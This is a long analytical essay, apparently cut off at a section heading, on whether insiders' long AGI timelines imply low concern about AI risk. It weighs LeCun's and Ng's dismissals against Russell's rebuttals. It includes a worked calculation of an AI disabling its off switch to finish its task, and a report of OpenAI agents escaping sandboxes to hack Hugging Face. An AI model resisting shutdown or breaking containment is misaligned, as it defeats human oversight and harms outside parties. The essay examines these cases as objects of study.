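# Do long AGI timelines among AI insiders imply low concern about AI risk?

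## What a timeline claims and what a risk estimate claims

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. People who work in AI disagree about when it will arrive and how dangerous it would be. Some think it could lead to human extinction, or to people permanently losing control of the world to AI systems. Listeners often treat these two disagreements as one, so when a researcher says AGI is decades away, they conclude that the researcher sees little danger in it.

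Some people reason this way about their own views. A commenter on *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a philosopher's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that AI risk was unimportant because there was "no good reason to believe we will develop ASI in near future" (artificial superintelligence, or AI well beyond human ability). Journalists also conflate timelines with risk. In January 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, remarked that progress was going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. The Irish Examiner ran the story under the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, although his remark was about the pace of progress, not extinction.

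The commenter's conclusion may follow from their other beliefs, but not from the date alone, which is only one of the two numbers that go into a risk estimate.

### The two numbers and how they combine

A timeline is a person's forecast of when AGI will arrive. People usually give it as a median, the year by which they think AGI is 50% likely to have arrived.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent collapse or loss of control. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel introduced Kokotajlo as someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying that people will probably not all be dead that soon, but that they will probably lose control to misaligned AIs unless the AI companies slow down substantially. Both outcomes would be existential catastrophes, provided the loss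 of control is permanent.

Conditional risk is the probability of existential catastrophe given that people have built AGI. It depends on factors that AGI's arrival date does not settle, above all whether people have solved alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers and users intend.

Write *r(t)* for the conditional risk if AGI arrives in year *t*. The chance of catastrophe by some year *T* is then a sum over all the years up to *T*:

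$$P(\text{catastrophe by } T) = \sum_{t \le T} P(\text{AGI arrives in year } t) \times r(t)$$

The timeline supplies the first factor and affects the second only if the person thinks the danger depends on when AGI arrives. The sum simplifies in two ways. It assigns each catastrophe to the year AGI arrived, so a collapse in 2060 that began with AGI built in 2039 counts toward the total for 2040. It also leaves out disasters that weaker AI might cause before AGI exists. If conditional risk is the same for every year, the sum reduces to the chance of AGI by *T* times *r*.

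Suppose person A thinks AGI is 90% likely by 2040 and puts conditional risk at 2%. A's chance of catastrophe by 2040 is 0.9 × 0.02, or 1.8%. Person B thinks AGI is 20% likely by 2040 but puts conditional risk at 30%, which gives 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%. B has the longer timeline, but B's risk estimate is more than three times A's. If B also thinks AGI is 90% likely by 2100, B's estimate for the century is 27%. With conditional risk at 2%, A's estimate can't exceed 2% even if A is certain that AGI is coming.

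The choice of *T* does a lot of work here. Suppose that A gives 50% to AGI by 2030 and B gives 2%.

| Horizon | A: chance of AGI | A: chance of catastrophe | B: chance of AGI | B: chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 50% | 1.0% | 2% | 0.6% |
| 2040 | 90% | 1.8% | 20% | 6% |
| 2100 | 99% | 2.0% | 90% | 27% |

A is the more worried of the two about the period up to 2030, entirely because A's timeline is shorter. Over a longer horizon the order flips, because nearly everyone who expects AGI this century puts the probability of its arrival within that horizon close to 1, leaving only the difference in conditional risk. Two people with identical beliefs can therefore give opposite answers to "how worried are you about AI?" if one is thinking of the next five years and the other of their children's lifetime.

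When Patel hosted a debate between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, he proposed that timelines were a big crux between them. For catastrophe "within the next few years", that is almost necessarily true, because someone who doubts that superintelligence will exist by 2029 must also doubt that it will have taken over by then. But Patel also reports a separate crux, which is how well future AIs will treat people once the AIs outnumber and outthink them. That is a dispute about conditional risk, and the two men could still disagree about it even if they agreed on when superintelligence will arrive.

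Conditional risk may depend on when AGI arrives. Suppose B expects safety research to progress in the extra decades, so that the risk is 30% for AGI built by 2040 and only 10% for AGI built later. B's figure for the century then falls from 27% to 13% (6% from the early years, plus 70% × 10% from the later ones). Even if B thought AGI built after 2040 posed no danger, the 6% would remain, three times A's maximum. People who think delay makes things worse would raise the later risk instead, and whether later arrival lowers the danger is a separate dispute.

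A few insiders state their timeline and their risk estimate separately, which makes both easier to understand. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano, an alignment researcher who formerly worked at OpenAI, gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence strong enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year. He also gave a 50% chance that things end disastrously if developers press ahead as fast as they can. Multiplying the two gives about a 17% chance of a disaster that starts within the year, provided that the 50% still applies if superintelligence arrives that early. Someone could think superintelligence is thirty years away and still put the conditional risk at 50%, as Christiano does.

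### Four combinations

Timeline skepticism is the view that AGI will arrive later than most of the industry says. Risk dismissal is the view that existential catastrophe from AI is too unlikely to deserve serious attention, whenever AGI arrives. A person can hold one, both, or neither.

| | Low conditional risk | High conditional risk |
|---|---|---|
| AGI early | Huge changes soon, probably manageable | Danger within years |
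| AGI late | No hurry, and little to fear at the end of the wait | Danger decades off, and a question of how to use the time |

Inferring low concern from long timelines assumes that few or no insiders fall in the bottom right cell, which combines long timelines with high concern. The arithmetic gives no reason to expect that cell to be empty, but surveys can measure how many insiders are in it.

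Concern also includes a judgment about what is worth doing, which the table leaves out and which a person can make at any level of risk. The commenter who saw no superintelligence coming added that, even at a 1% chance within the decade, AI safety work would be a poor use of effort, because plenty of people already do it and nobody can usefully study a technology that does not exist. The post itself, *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, reaches the opposite conclusion from the same number. It argues that a 1% chance, within ten years, of a technology humanity might not survive is already enough to justify urgent research and precaution. Neither argument depends on the median date.

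### What the dates refer to

AI insiders, broadly defined, are the people who build AI at companies, the academics who study it, and the researchers, forecasters and policy specialists who follow it professionally. Company staff can see unreleased models, but they also have a product to sell and investors to reassure.

Insiders also attach their dates to different events. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several, including a system with particular capabilities, an effect in the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, a visible AI takeover, and the death of everyone. A date for a capability is a timeline in the sense used above. A date for takeover or extinction also includes a risk estimate, since a person who thinks takeover unlikely has no median date for it. It therefore helps to know which kind of date someone means when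 they say their "timeline" is short.

A single year also leaves out most of what a forecaster believes. The philosopher Toby Ord argues this in *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Ord's median is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100. He also gives about a one-in-five chance that such AI arrives within five years, which a reader reassured by the 2038 median would miss.

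Ord also suggests that some of the apparent disagreement comes from people describing different parts of similar probability curves for when AGI will arrive. People who worry about catastrophe talk about the early years, because an early arrival would matter so much and the world would be least prepared for it. More conservative people talk about the years when arrival is most probable. If that is right, the date a person mentions partly reflects how worried they already are, and a listener who assumes the date explains the worry has cause and effect reversed.

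### The spread of forecasts in late 2026

The shortest prominent timelines now come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. This means, roughly, AI so capable that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance, depending on the forecaster, that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028, which is a closer match to AGI. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. This assumption further complicates the inference from long timelines to low concern, since someone who expects alarmed governments or companies to halt development would give a later date because they think the danger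 is real.

These forecasts moved back and forth within a single year. In January Kokotajlo, who belongs to the group, was moving dates further into the future. In April the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for an "automated coder" (AI that a company would value above its entire staff of human software engineers) from late 2029 to mid 2028. The November change was larger. Its biggest cause was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The report estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate and that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speedup attributable to AI. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speedup that large by November was under 4% even in their most aggressive model.

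A panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers gave much longer timelines in a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The survey used a demanding definition of AGI: a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median expert put the date at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, put it at 2047.

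The 2050 figure goes with the 80%, because it assumes that AGI arrives this century. Without that assumption, the year of even odds falls somewhere between 2050 and 2065. The same rough multiplication puts the chance of AGI by 2039 at about 20% (80% × 25%), which matches Person B's timeline almost to the year. B's 30% conditional risk is made up, but B's dates are those of a typical expert on this panel.

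The panel's dates may be too late. The panel answered six months before the METR report. It also forecast the longest software task, measured in a human expert's working time, that any model would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public were much too slow, AI experts were too slow by less, and company leaders were slightly too fast. However, errors over 18 months do not show how far off a forecast for 2050 is.

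Many people fall between these ends. Patel, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz thinks the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat under 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, which is late by comparison, but Erdil still sees around a 20% chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029.

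Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree largely about the "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI research so efficiently, on a roughly fixed stock of chips and data, that each improvement speeds up the next and years of progress fit into months. Erdil gives this 10–20% over the next three years, and Kokotajlo more than 50%. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) traces the disagreement to what happens after AI research is automated. People with long timelines often accept that this automation may come soon, but doubt that it leads quickly to AI that beats experts in every other field, because the data for those fields has to come from outside the lab. Tadepalli points out that METR's report covered only the automation of AI research, so it gives people who doubt the later step no reason to change their minds. The disagreement is about how fast progress spreads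 from one field to the others, and neither side's view implies anything about whether the resulting systems would be safe.

### How "long" came to mean about a decade

A timeline is long if its median date is clearly later than the prevailing forecasts inside the leading AI companies at the time, so what counts as long changes as those forecasts change. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. A month later, he said something similar would almost certainly arrive by 2030. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October 2025 that OpenAI had an internal goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but that it might "totally fail" to meet it. A median in the second half of the 2030s is long compared with these dates.

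A timeline that counts as long today would have been strikingly short ten years ago. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, traced the change in her April 2025 essay *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*. She recalls a 2016 post that spent 8,500 words defending the claim that advanced AI had more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. Back then, "short" meant a real chance of advanced AI within 10 or 20 years, and "long" meant no sign of it for the next 30 or so. Forethought reports that the average forecast of the time left until AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about 5 over five years. Erdil, whom Ord offers as a good example of long timelines, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work, and has since come down to 2040 for full automation.

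The shift has gone furthest among people close to the technology. In *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack*, a forum thread about the essay, one reader described a room of computational physicists who had recently been asked whether AI could soon take over their jobs. They laughed and answered "not in our lifetimes". Erdil expects AI to advance far faster than those physicists do.

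The older meaning also explains where the inference came from. In the debate Toner describes, people with long timelines concluded that advanced AI was so far away that it made sense to ignore it and work on present problems such as bias, surveillance and poor labour conditions. Some dismissed concerns about advanced AI as science fiction. Long timelines and a lack of worry went together, so a listener who heard a long timeline could fairly guess that the speaker wasn't worried. Toner thinks the argument made sense on both sides, since preparation might take a decade or two and they disagreed about whether the technology was closer than that. A median of 2040 is fourteen years away, within the 10 to 20 years that people once gave as their reason to start preparing immediately.

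## Insiders who expect slow progress and dismiss existential risk

Some prominent insiders still hold the two views that went together in the older debate, that AGI is a long way off and that it will not threaten humanity. The best known is Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now executive chairman of his own company, AMI Labs. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks that underlies current AI. Hinton and Bengio both warn publicly about the dangers of AI, but LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

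LeCun argues that machines are still far from human ability, and that machines that reach it will stay under human control. Headlines often merge these claims, but he dismisses existential risk mainly because of the second.

### LeCun's statements from 2023 to 2026

At a Meta event in Paris in 2023, LeCun told the BBC that AI would undoubtedly surpass human intelligence, though it would take years if not decades. According to Mogg, in *AI ‘godfather’ says fears of existential threat are overblown*, LeCun also called the idea of a superintelligent AI escaping human control "preposterously ridiculous". He said such a system would run in a data centre with an off switch, and that people wouldn't build it if they realised it wasn't safe.

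LeCun gave his fullest account in TIME's *Yann LeCun*, an interview from the same year. He said that large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind current chatbots, had worked better than he expected, but that making them bigger would not produce human intelligence. He called LLMs "an off-ramp" on the highway towards truly intelligent machines. He also said that nobody yet had a good design for a superintelligent system, so engineers had not begun to work out how to make one safe.

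He was more specific about dates in a lecture on 1 April 2026. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that "at the very best" people might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to human intelligence, but would not have reached it. His main reason was that LLMs can't predict what their actions will do to the physical world. AMI Labs is trying to build systems that can, using what he calls world models. Given the current state of the world and an imagined action, a world model predicts the next state, and the system uses those predictions to plan.

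This puts human-level AI after April 2031 even in LeCun's best case, later than the leading companies' chief executives expect. He gave no median estimate, and a month later, in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, he said only that current methods would not lead to human-level AI "for quite a while". He said AI tools were powerful but still not very good at reasoning.

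That last remark later looked wrong. On 12 October, LeCun told an audience in Seoul that current AI merely reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, but he now made an exception for mathematics and software. In November, a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, took the proof as a sign that superintelligence was arriving. LeCun replied that an AI that still can't drive is a funny sort of superintelligence (Imperatrice 2026, *La superintelligence est en train d’arriver*).

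LeCun's timeline has not clearly moved, since "years if not decades" in 2023 is compatible with "not within five years" in 2026. His examples of what machines can't do did change, from reasoning in May to driving in November. His opinion of extinction risk stayed the same throughout.

### Ng, Kaplan and Jordan

Andrew Ng helped start Google Brain, Google's deep-learning research group. In 2015, when he worked for the Chinese search company Baidu, he told an interviewer that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He said that evil AI might appear in hundreds or thousands of years, which was too far away for him to know how to work on it productively. The full remark is in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, and Robohub (2015), which reposted the interview under the same title, dates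 it to 27 February. Ng repeated the comparison in an article by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017), adding that he saw no clear path to sentient AI.

Ng has since stopped basing his dismissal of extinction risk on long timelines. In a December 2023 statement to a US Senate forum on AI, he said he saw no "plausible path" from AI to human extinction and put the chance of one scenario at about one in 10 million over a century (*Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*). He did not argue there that advanced AI was far away. In September 2026, he told Bloomberg TV that extinction warnings were "much more science fiction than science" (Constantin 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*).

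Jerry Kaplan earned one of the first doctorates in AI, in 1979, and now teaches at Stanford. He founded companies including Teknowledge, which sold early AI systems built on experts' rules, and GO Corporation, a pioneer of tablet computing. In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, a conversation with Lehmann (2026), he said the public fear that AI systems will come alive, realise that people are exploiting them and wipe out humanity is "complete and absolute nonsense". His objection does not depend on when AGI arrives. He does see risks in AI, particularly from agents (systems that take actions as well as answering questions), and wants the public debate to focus on near-term problems such as cybersecurity and product liability.

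Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning pioneer and professor emeritus at Berkeley, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that superintelligence is "a science-fiction term". According to Jordan, Hinton thinks researchers have worked out how the brain learns and can reproduce it in silicon, so they could run many copies, pool what the copies learn and get exponential growth. Jordan finds none of these steps credible.

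### Which arguments depend on the date

If AGI arrived in 2027, some of these arguments would fail, and others would be no stronger or weaker than they are now.

| Argument | Who has made it | If AGI arrived in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Worrying now is premature | Ng (2015, 2017) | Collapses |
| Nobody can make safe what nobody has designed | LeCun (2023), Ng (2015) | Collapses |
| Current AI isn't smart enough to take control | LeCun (2026) | Collapses |
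| Hinton's route to superintelligence isn't credible | Jordan (2026) | Collapses, if AGI came by that route |
| Intelligence brings no wish to dominate | LeCun (2023) | Unaffected |
| Designers can build in guardrails, and people can use the off switch | LeCun (2023) | Partly affected |
| Failures so far are ordinary engineering faults | LeCun, Jordan (2026) | Unaffected |
| Takeover is science fiction | Ng, Kaplan, LeCun (2026) | Unaffected |
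| A takeover needs several very unlikely steps | Ng (2023) | Unaffected |

LeCun appears in both halves of the table, but two of his statements show that his dismissal of existential risk doesn't rest mainly on expecting slow progress. He told the BBC that machines would surpass people, but still dismissed the danger. In the TIME interview, he said Hinton thinks LLMs are smarter than LeCun thinks they are and is more optimistic that they will lead to human-level AI. By LeCun's account, Hinton therefore concluded that people need to worry about superintelligent machines, because a more intelligent entity will want to take over. LeCun disagreed about LLMs, but the idea he called "just wrong" was that intelligence leads to a desire for control. That objection would still apply if he adopted Hinton's view of LLMs.

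Ng has gone further and replaced his argument with one that doesn't depend on timelines. His Mars remark relied entirely on AGI being far off, but his Senate estimate would be the same even if AGI were due within the year.

### Is it too early to worry?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered the Mars remark in 2019 in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He asks the reader to imagine that astronomers detect a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069. Nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody could say in advance how long a solution would take. A problem fifty years away is already urgent if preparing for it might take fifty years.

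Russell also thinks the comparison with Mars is misleading. Worrying about overpopulation there sounds absurd partly because nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies are putting enormous resources into more capable AI. He suggests that a closer parallel would be planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

Russell's asteroid analogy is a good answer to the claim that AGI is far off, but a weaker answer to Ng's other claim, that he didn't know how to work on the problem productively. Astronomers know what an asteroid is and can calculate its path, but in 2015 nobody knew how AGI would be built. LeCun made a similar point in 2023, when he said there was no good design for a superintelligent system to make safe. Someone could accept Russell's argument about lead times and still doubt that early work would help much.

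Ng's own later writing counts against that doubt. A week after the Senate forum, he described an experiment in a letter to his readers, *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them*. He gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, a function to start a global nuclear war. He then told it that humans were the biggest cause of carbon emissions and asked it to reduce them. He tried many versions of the prompt, and GPT-4 never called the function, choosing options such as a publicity campaign about climate change. Ng credited the good behaviour of such models to reinforcement learning from human feedback and related methods, in which developers train a model towards the answers that people rate highly. So by 2023, years before AGI, Ng was citing the results of productive work on making AI behave.

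LeCun claims that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity, and the people he is arguing with mostly agreed. In 2023 Bengio said that existing systems were nowhere near posing an existential risk, though Mogg quotes his worry about more advanced versions. The disagreement is about future AI, and the shortcomings of current systems are weak evidence about that unless they are hard to fix.

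Another problem with the remark about driving is that it treats a weakness in one ability as a limit on the whole system. Russell discusses a similar argument by Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, who wrote that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, but this hasn't made them more powerful than us. A system could drive poorly and still be better than people at abilities that would help it get its way, such as planning, persuasion or hacking. LeCun's observation may well be a good reason to expect AGI later, but it gives little reason to expect the systems that come before AGI to be harmless.

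### Does intelligence bring a wish to dominate?

LeCun's central argument is that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. He told TIME that this desire belongs to social, hierarchical species, and that humans have it because they evolved that way. Orangutans, he said, are clever but not social, and have no wish to dominate anyone. Even among humans, those who want to be leaders are mostly not the most intelligent. Machines have no such evolutionary history, so he thinks people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human nature onto them. Russell quotes an earlier version of the argument, in which LeCun said that AIs would have no self-preservation instincts or jealousy unless people built these emotions into them.

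This is a convincing argument against the idea that any sufficiently smart thing will crave power, but it leaves out a second route to the same behaviour. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, in which the same means are useful for many different goals. Whatever a system is trying to achieve, it will usually do better if it stays switched on, has more resources, and stops others from interfering. It needs no instinct to pursue these things. Russell says that a machine would avoid being switched off because "it's hard to achieve objectives if you're dead".

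A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose a system will complete its task with probability *s* if it stays on. Its operators will switch it off before it finishes with probability *q*. The system can also disable the switch, which lowers its chance of success by some amount *c*, because doing so takes time or might go wrong. Its chances are then:

$$\text{leave the switch alone: } (1-q)\,s \qquad\qquad \text{disable it: } s - c$$

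A system that picks the plan most likely to succeed will disable the switch whenever *c* is less than *q* × *s*. Suppose it has a 90% chance of finishing if it isn't switched off, and a 20% chance of being switched off. Leaving the switch alone gives it a 72% chance of success, so disabling the switch is better as long as doing so lowers its chance of success by less than 18 percentage points. The calculation is the same whether the task is curing a disease or calculating digits of pi.

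LeCun's side can reasonably question the calculation's assumptions. It describes a system that knows about the switch, plans far enough ahead for the switch to matter, and ranks its plans only by their chance of success. A chatbot that answers a question and stops has almost nothing to gain from staying on. Russell's argument targets what he calls the standard model of AI, in which a machine pursues a fixed objective that people gave it. Current LLMs don't fit that model neatly. They learned from an enormous amount of human writing and then from human ratings, and they often correctly predict what people would object to, as GPT-4 did in Ng's experiment.

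But the systems LeCun wants to build fit the calculation better than chatbots do. A machine with a world model predicts the results of its actions and plans towards an objective. If it works as he hopes, it will be able to predict that it won't finish its task if somebody switches it off. LeCun clearly knows that such a machine would need limits, because he has proposed some.

### Can designers build in guardrails?

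LeCun proposes hard-wiring objectives into the system so that it can't produce an output that violates them while carrying out a task. He told TIME that writing these guardrails is less difficult than people have made it out to be, because it resembles writing laws for people. In the calculation above, a guardrail would remove "disable the switch" from the list of plans, however well that plan scored.

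This would work for any harmful plan that the designers thought to rule out, but Russell worries about the others. He argues that people cannot specify an objective completely and correctly, and a list of forbidden actions has the same weakness because it covers only what its writers foresaw. Laws for people have gaps too, but societies cope because courts interpret the laws, legislators amend them after something goes wrong, and no lawbreaker is vastly more capable than everyone else. Those conditions might not hold for a superintelligent system, at least not if its first serious breach were irreversible.

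People also can't rely on the system's intelligence to fill gaps in its objective. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of a goal would have to understand the problems it was causing. Russell replies that it might understand them and carry on, because its objective doesn't count them as problems. Similarly, he says, a self-driving car won't start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 as it becomes a better driver.

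LeCun answers that engineers improve such things by trial and error, and he compared superintelligence to jet airliners. Nobody in 1960, he said, would have put a thousand people on the first transatlantic jet without testing it. Engineers made airliners extremely safe over decades of fine-tuning, and imagining hundreds of ways for a turbojet to explode would not have taught anyone how to build a reliable one. In Seoul he argued that, with proper safety standards, AI is safer to develop than jets. He also said that AI improves gradually across many fields, so a superpowered AI cannot suddenly appear and rule humanity. 박 (2026) reports these remarks in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, for the Korean news site iNews24.

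If progress is gradual, people will have weaker systems to learn from before they build dangerous ones, which is a serious point in LeCun's favour. His comparison with jets is less reassuring than he intends. TIME's editors added a note to the interview pointing out that the process he described killed thousands of passengers. The aviation industry survived those deaths and learned from them, but people couldn't do the same after extinction or permanent loss of control. The analogy therefore works only if early AI failures stay small, which is disputed.

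LeCun's comparison with jets also depends on a long timeline. He says it took decades to make airliners safe, and if AGI arrived in 2027, developers wouldn't have decades to make it safe. The guardrails he describes are for a kind of system he thinks nobody has designed yet, so they wouldn't protect anyone from an AGI built on today's LLMs. He said in Seoul that developers can fine-tune LLMs not to give dangerous answers, but that is a weaker promise than "cannot, by construction". At Brown he criticized current agents, saying that acting without being able to predict the consequences "might be dangerous".

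LeCun would therefore still dismiss existential risk if AGI were coming soon, but one of his arguments would be weaker. He would still think that intelligence brings no wish to dominate, that people can switch machines off, and that AI takeover is fiction. He would have to give up the idea that AGI will have guardrails built into its design, unless his own approach produced it first.

Russell also rejects the off switch as a safeguard. He writes that a superintelligent system would have thought of it already, and that people could no more "just switch it off" than they could beat the Go program AlphaGo by just putting stones on the right squares. His argument is strong for superintelligence but weak for much less capable systems. For systems in between, an off switch works as long as the operators notice that something is wrong and the system's activity is confined to machines they control.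 In July 2026 one company found that its agents' activity was not confined to machines it controlled.

### The Hugging Face hack

That month, OpenAI agents autonomously hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to be in sandboxes, computing environments meant to keep programs from affecting anything outside them.

LeCun has "zero concerns" about this hack or other recent incidents like it. He told Forlini that the agents "are doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". He thinks the incidents were "totally preventable" with better oversight and design, and that many AI companies don't understand cybersecurity at a basic level. Jordan has a similar view of the hack. He told Cerf that OpenAI had been running rather stupid experiments in which it let the agents do whatever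 they wanted and encouraged them, and that chemical engineers would never allow explosions just to see how bad things could get.

Others saw a failure of alignment. In their view, the leaky sandbox explains how the agents got out but not why they then attacked another company. The agents hacked Hugging Face as a step in their work, though nobody at OpenAI intended it. The theory of instrumental convergence would predict this of agents that care about little besides finishing a task.

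LeCun's own description fits this reading well, since a standard example of misalignment is an agent that does exactly what somebody asked by means that person would never have approved. The two sides largely agree about what happened but disagree about which safeguard failed. Either a sound sandbox or well-behaved agents would have prevented the incident. If Jordan is right that the experimenters encouraged the behaviour, the alignment reading is weaker, because the agents would have been closer to following orders. Blaming the sandbox alone would be much harder if agents attacked a target they had clearly been told to leave alone.

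More capable systems would test these readings harder. Sandboxes have flaws, and models that are better at hacking find more of them, so a company relying on containment has to improve it as fast as its models improve. LeCun thinks competent engineers can do this, but people who saw an alignment failure think containment will eventually fail and that the agents have to be trustworthy by then.

Someone can blame the engineering, as LeCun does, without sharing his calm. In the same week as his interview, an OpenAI safety researcher also pointed to AI companies' poor grasp of cybersecurity, but named it as one of the main reasons AI may do "great harm to the world".

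The incident is also relevant to Ng's view that models know by default to obey the law and avoid harm. In Ng's experiment, GPT-4 refused to start a nuclear war, an obvious and extreme harm. The agents broke into a company's systems, a less extreme act but still plainly illegal without permission. Ng's experiment was good evidence that models recognise flagrant harm in a short exchange, but it didn't test long tasks with many intermediate steps.

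### Is takeover just science fiction?

LeCun, Ng, Kaplan and Jordan all describe the fear of superintelligent AI as science fiction or something close to it. Kaplan rejects a scenario in which exploited AIs come alive and resent their masters. When Ng dismissed the danger in 2015 and 2017, he tied it to machines becoming sentient or turning evil.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Russell had already replied to this version of the fear in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They wrote that the risk comes from setting loose an optimisation process more intelligent than the people who specified its objectives, with results those people can't predict and may not be able to reverse. It doesn't require a spontaneous malevolent consciousness. They trace this concern to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who stated it in 1960. Kaplan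 may be entirely right to reject the fear he describes, but most worried researchers are concerned about something else.

The label is also weak because fiction sometimes describes things that later happen. A program that broke out of its enclosure and attacked another company's computers would have sounded like a film plot in 2015. The European Union's AI Act already treats loss of control as a subject for regulation. Constantin points out that its list of systemic risks includes unintended problems of control and models that copy themselves, in the same paragraph as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Legislators can be wrong about what is realistic, and including these risks in the Act doesn't show that a takeover is likely.

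### Ng's one in 10 million

Ng's Senate statement is the most useful of the dismissals for anyone who disagrees with it, because it puts numbers on each step. Ng estimates the chance that AI takes over and causes human extinction within 100 years. First, one of the world's top systems must go rogue and pick a goal that involves wiping out humanity, which he puts at under 0.1%. Then other leading systems must fail to notice and stop it, at under 1%. Finally, the rogue system must gain the ability to kill everyone, which he also puts at under 1%, since doing so would probably mean making Earth uninhabitable:

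$$0.001 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000}$$

He gives no separate probability for the arrival of AGI, so his risk estimate does not depend on when it arrives. Few insiders have said as clearly that the risk would be low even if AGI were built.

The multiplication is valid only if each figure assumes that the earlier steps have already happened, which makes the second and third figures harder to defend. If one leading system has a flaw that turns it against people, other systems trained in similar ways may share it. A system that has evaded detection and chosen extinction as its plan probably has a better chance than a typical system of acquiring the means to carry it out. Raising all three figures to 10% gives one in 1,000, which is 10,000 times Ng's estimate, and nothing in his statement rules those figures out.

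The third step also makes the estimate narrower than the risk that worries most people in this debate. Existential catastrophe includes permanent loss of control, which could happen while Earth stays habitable. Without that step, Ng's numbers give a risk of one in 100,000. That is still tiny, almost entirely because he puts the chance of a top system going badly wrong at any point in a century at 0.1%. He bases that figure on the good behaviour of 2023's models.

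Ng offered the calculation to illustrate a method and called some of its assumptions debatable, but he believed the real risk was vanishingly small. He thought the doomsday risk that most deserved study was that a person, terrorist group or state would deliberately use AI to do harm, for example by building a biological weapon. He also asked the Senate to fund agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Department of Energy to work out the steps behind each catastrophic scenario and estimate the odds more rigorously.

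## Insiders who expect slow progress and are still worried

LeCun and Ng think people will stay in control of AI no matter when AGI arrives. Some other insiders also expect AGI later than most of the industry does, but they think people could lose control of the world to it. They include Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI; Ege Erdil, who co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, and now works at Google DeepMind; and Steven Byrnes, who researches AI safety outside the companies. Karpathy and Byrnes describe ways that people could lose control. Erdil is less worried, and his concern is mostly that nobody has a sensible plan.

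### Karpathy's decade

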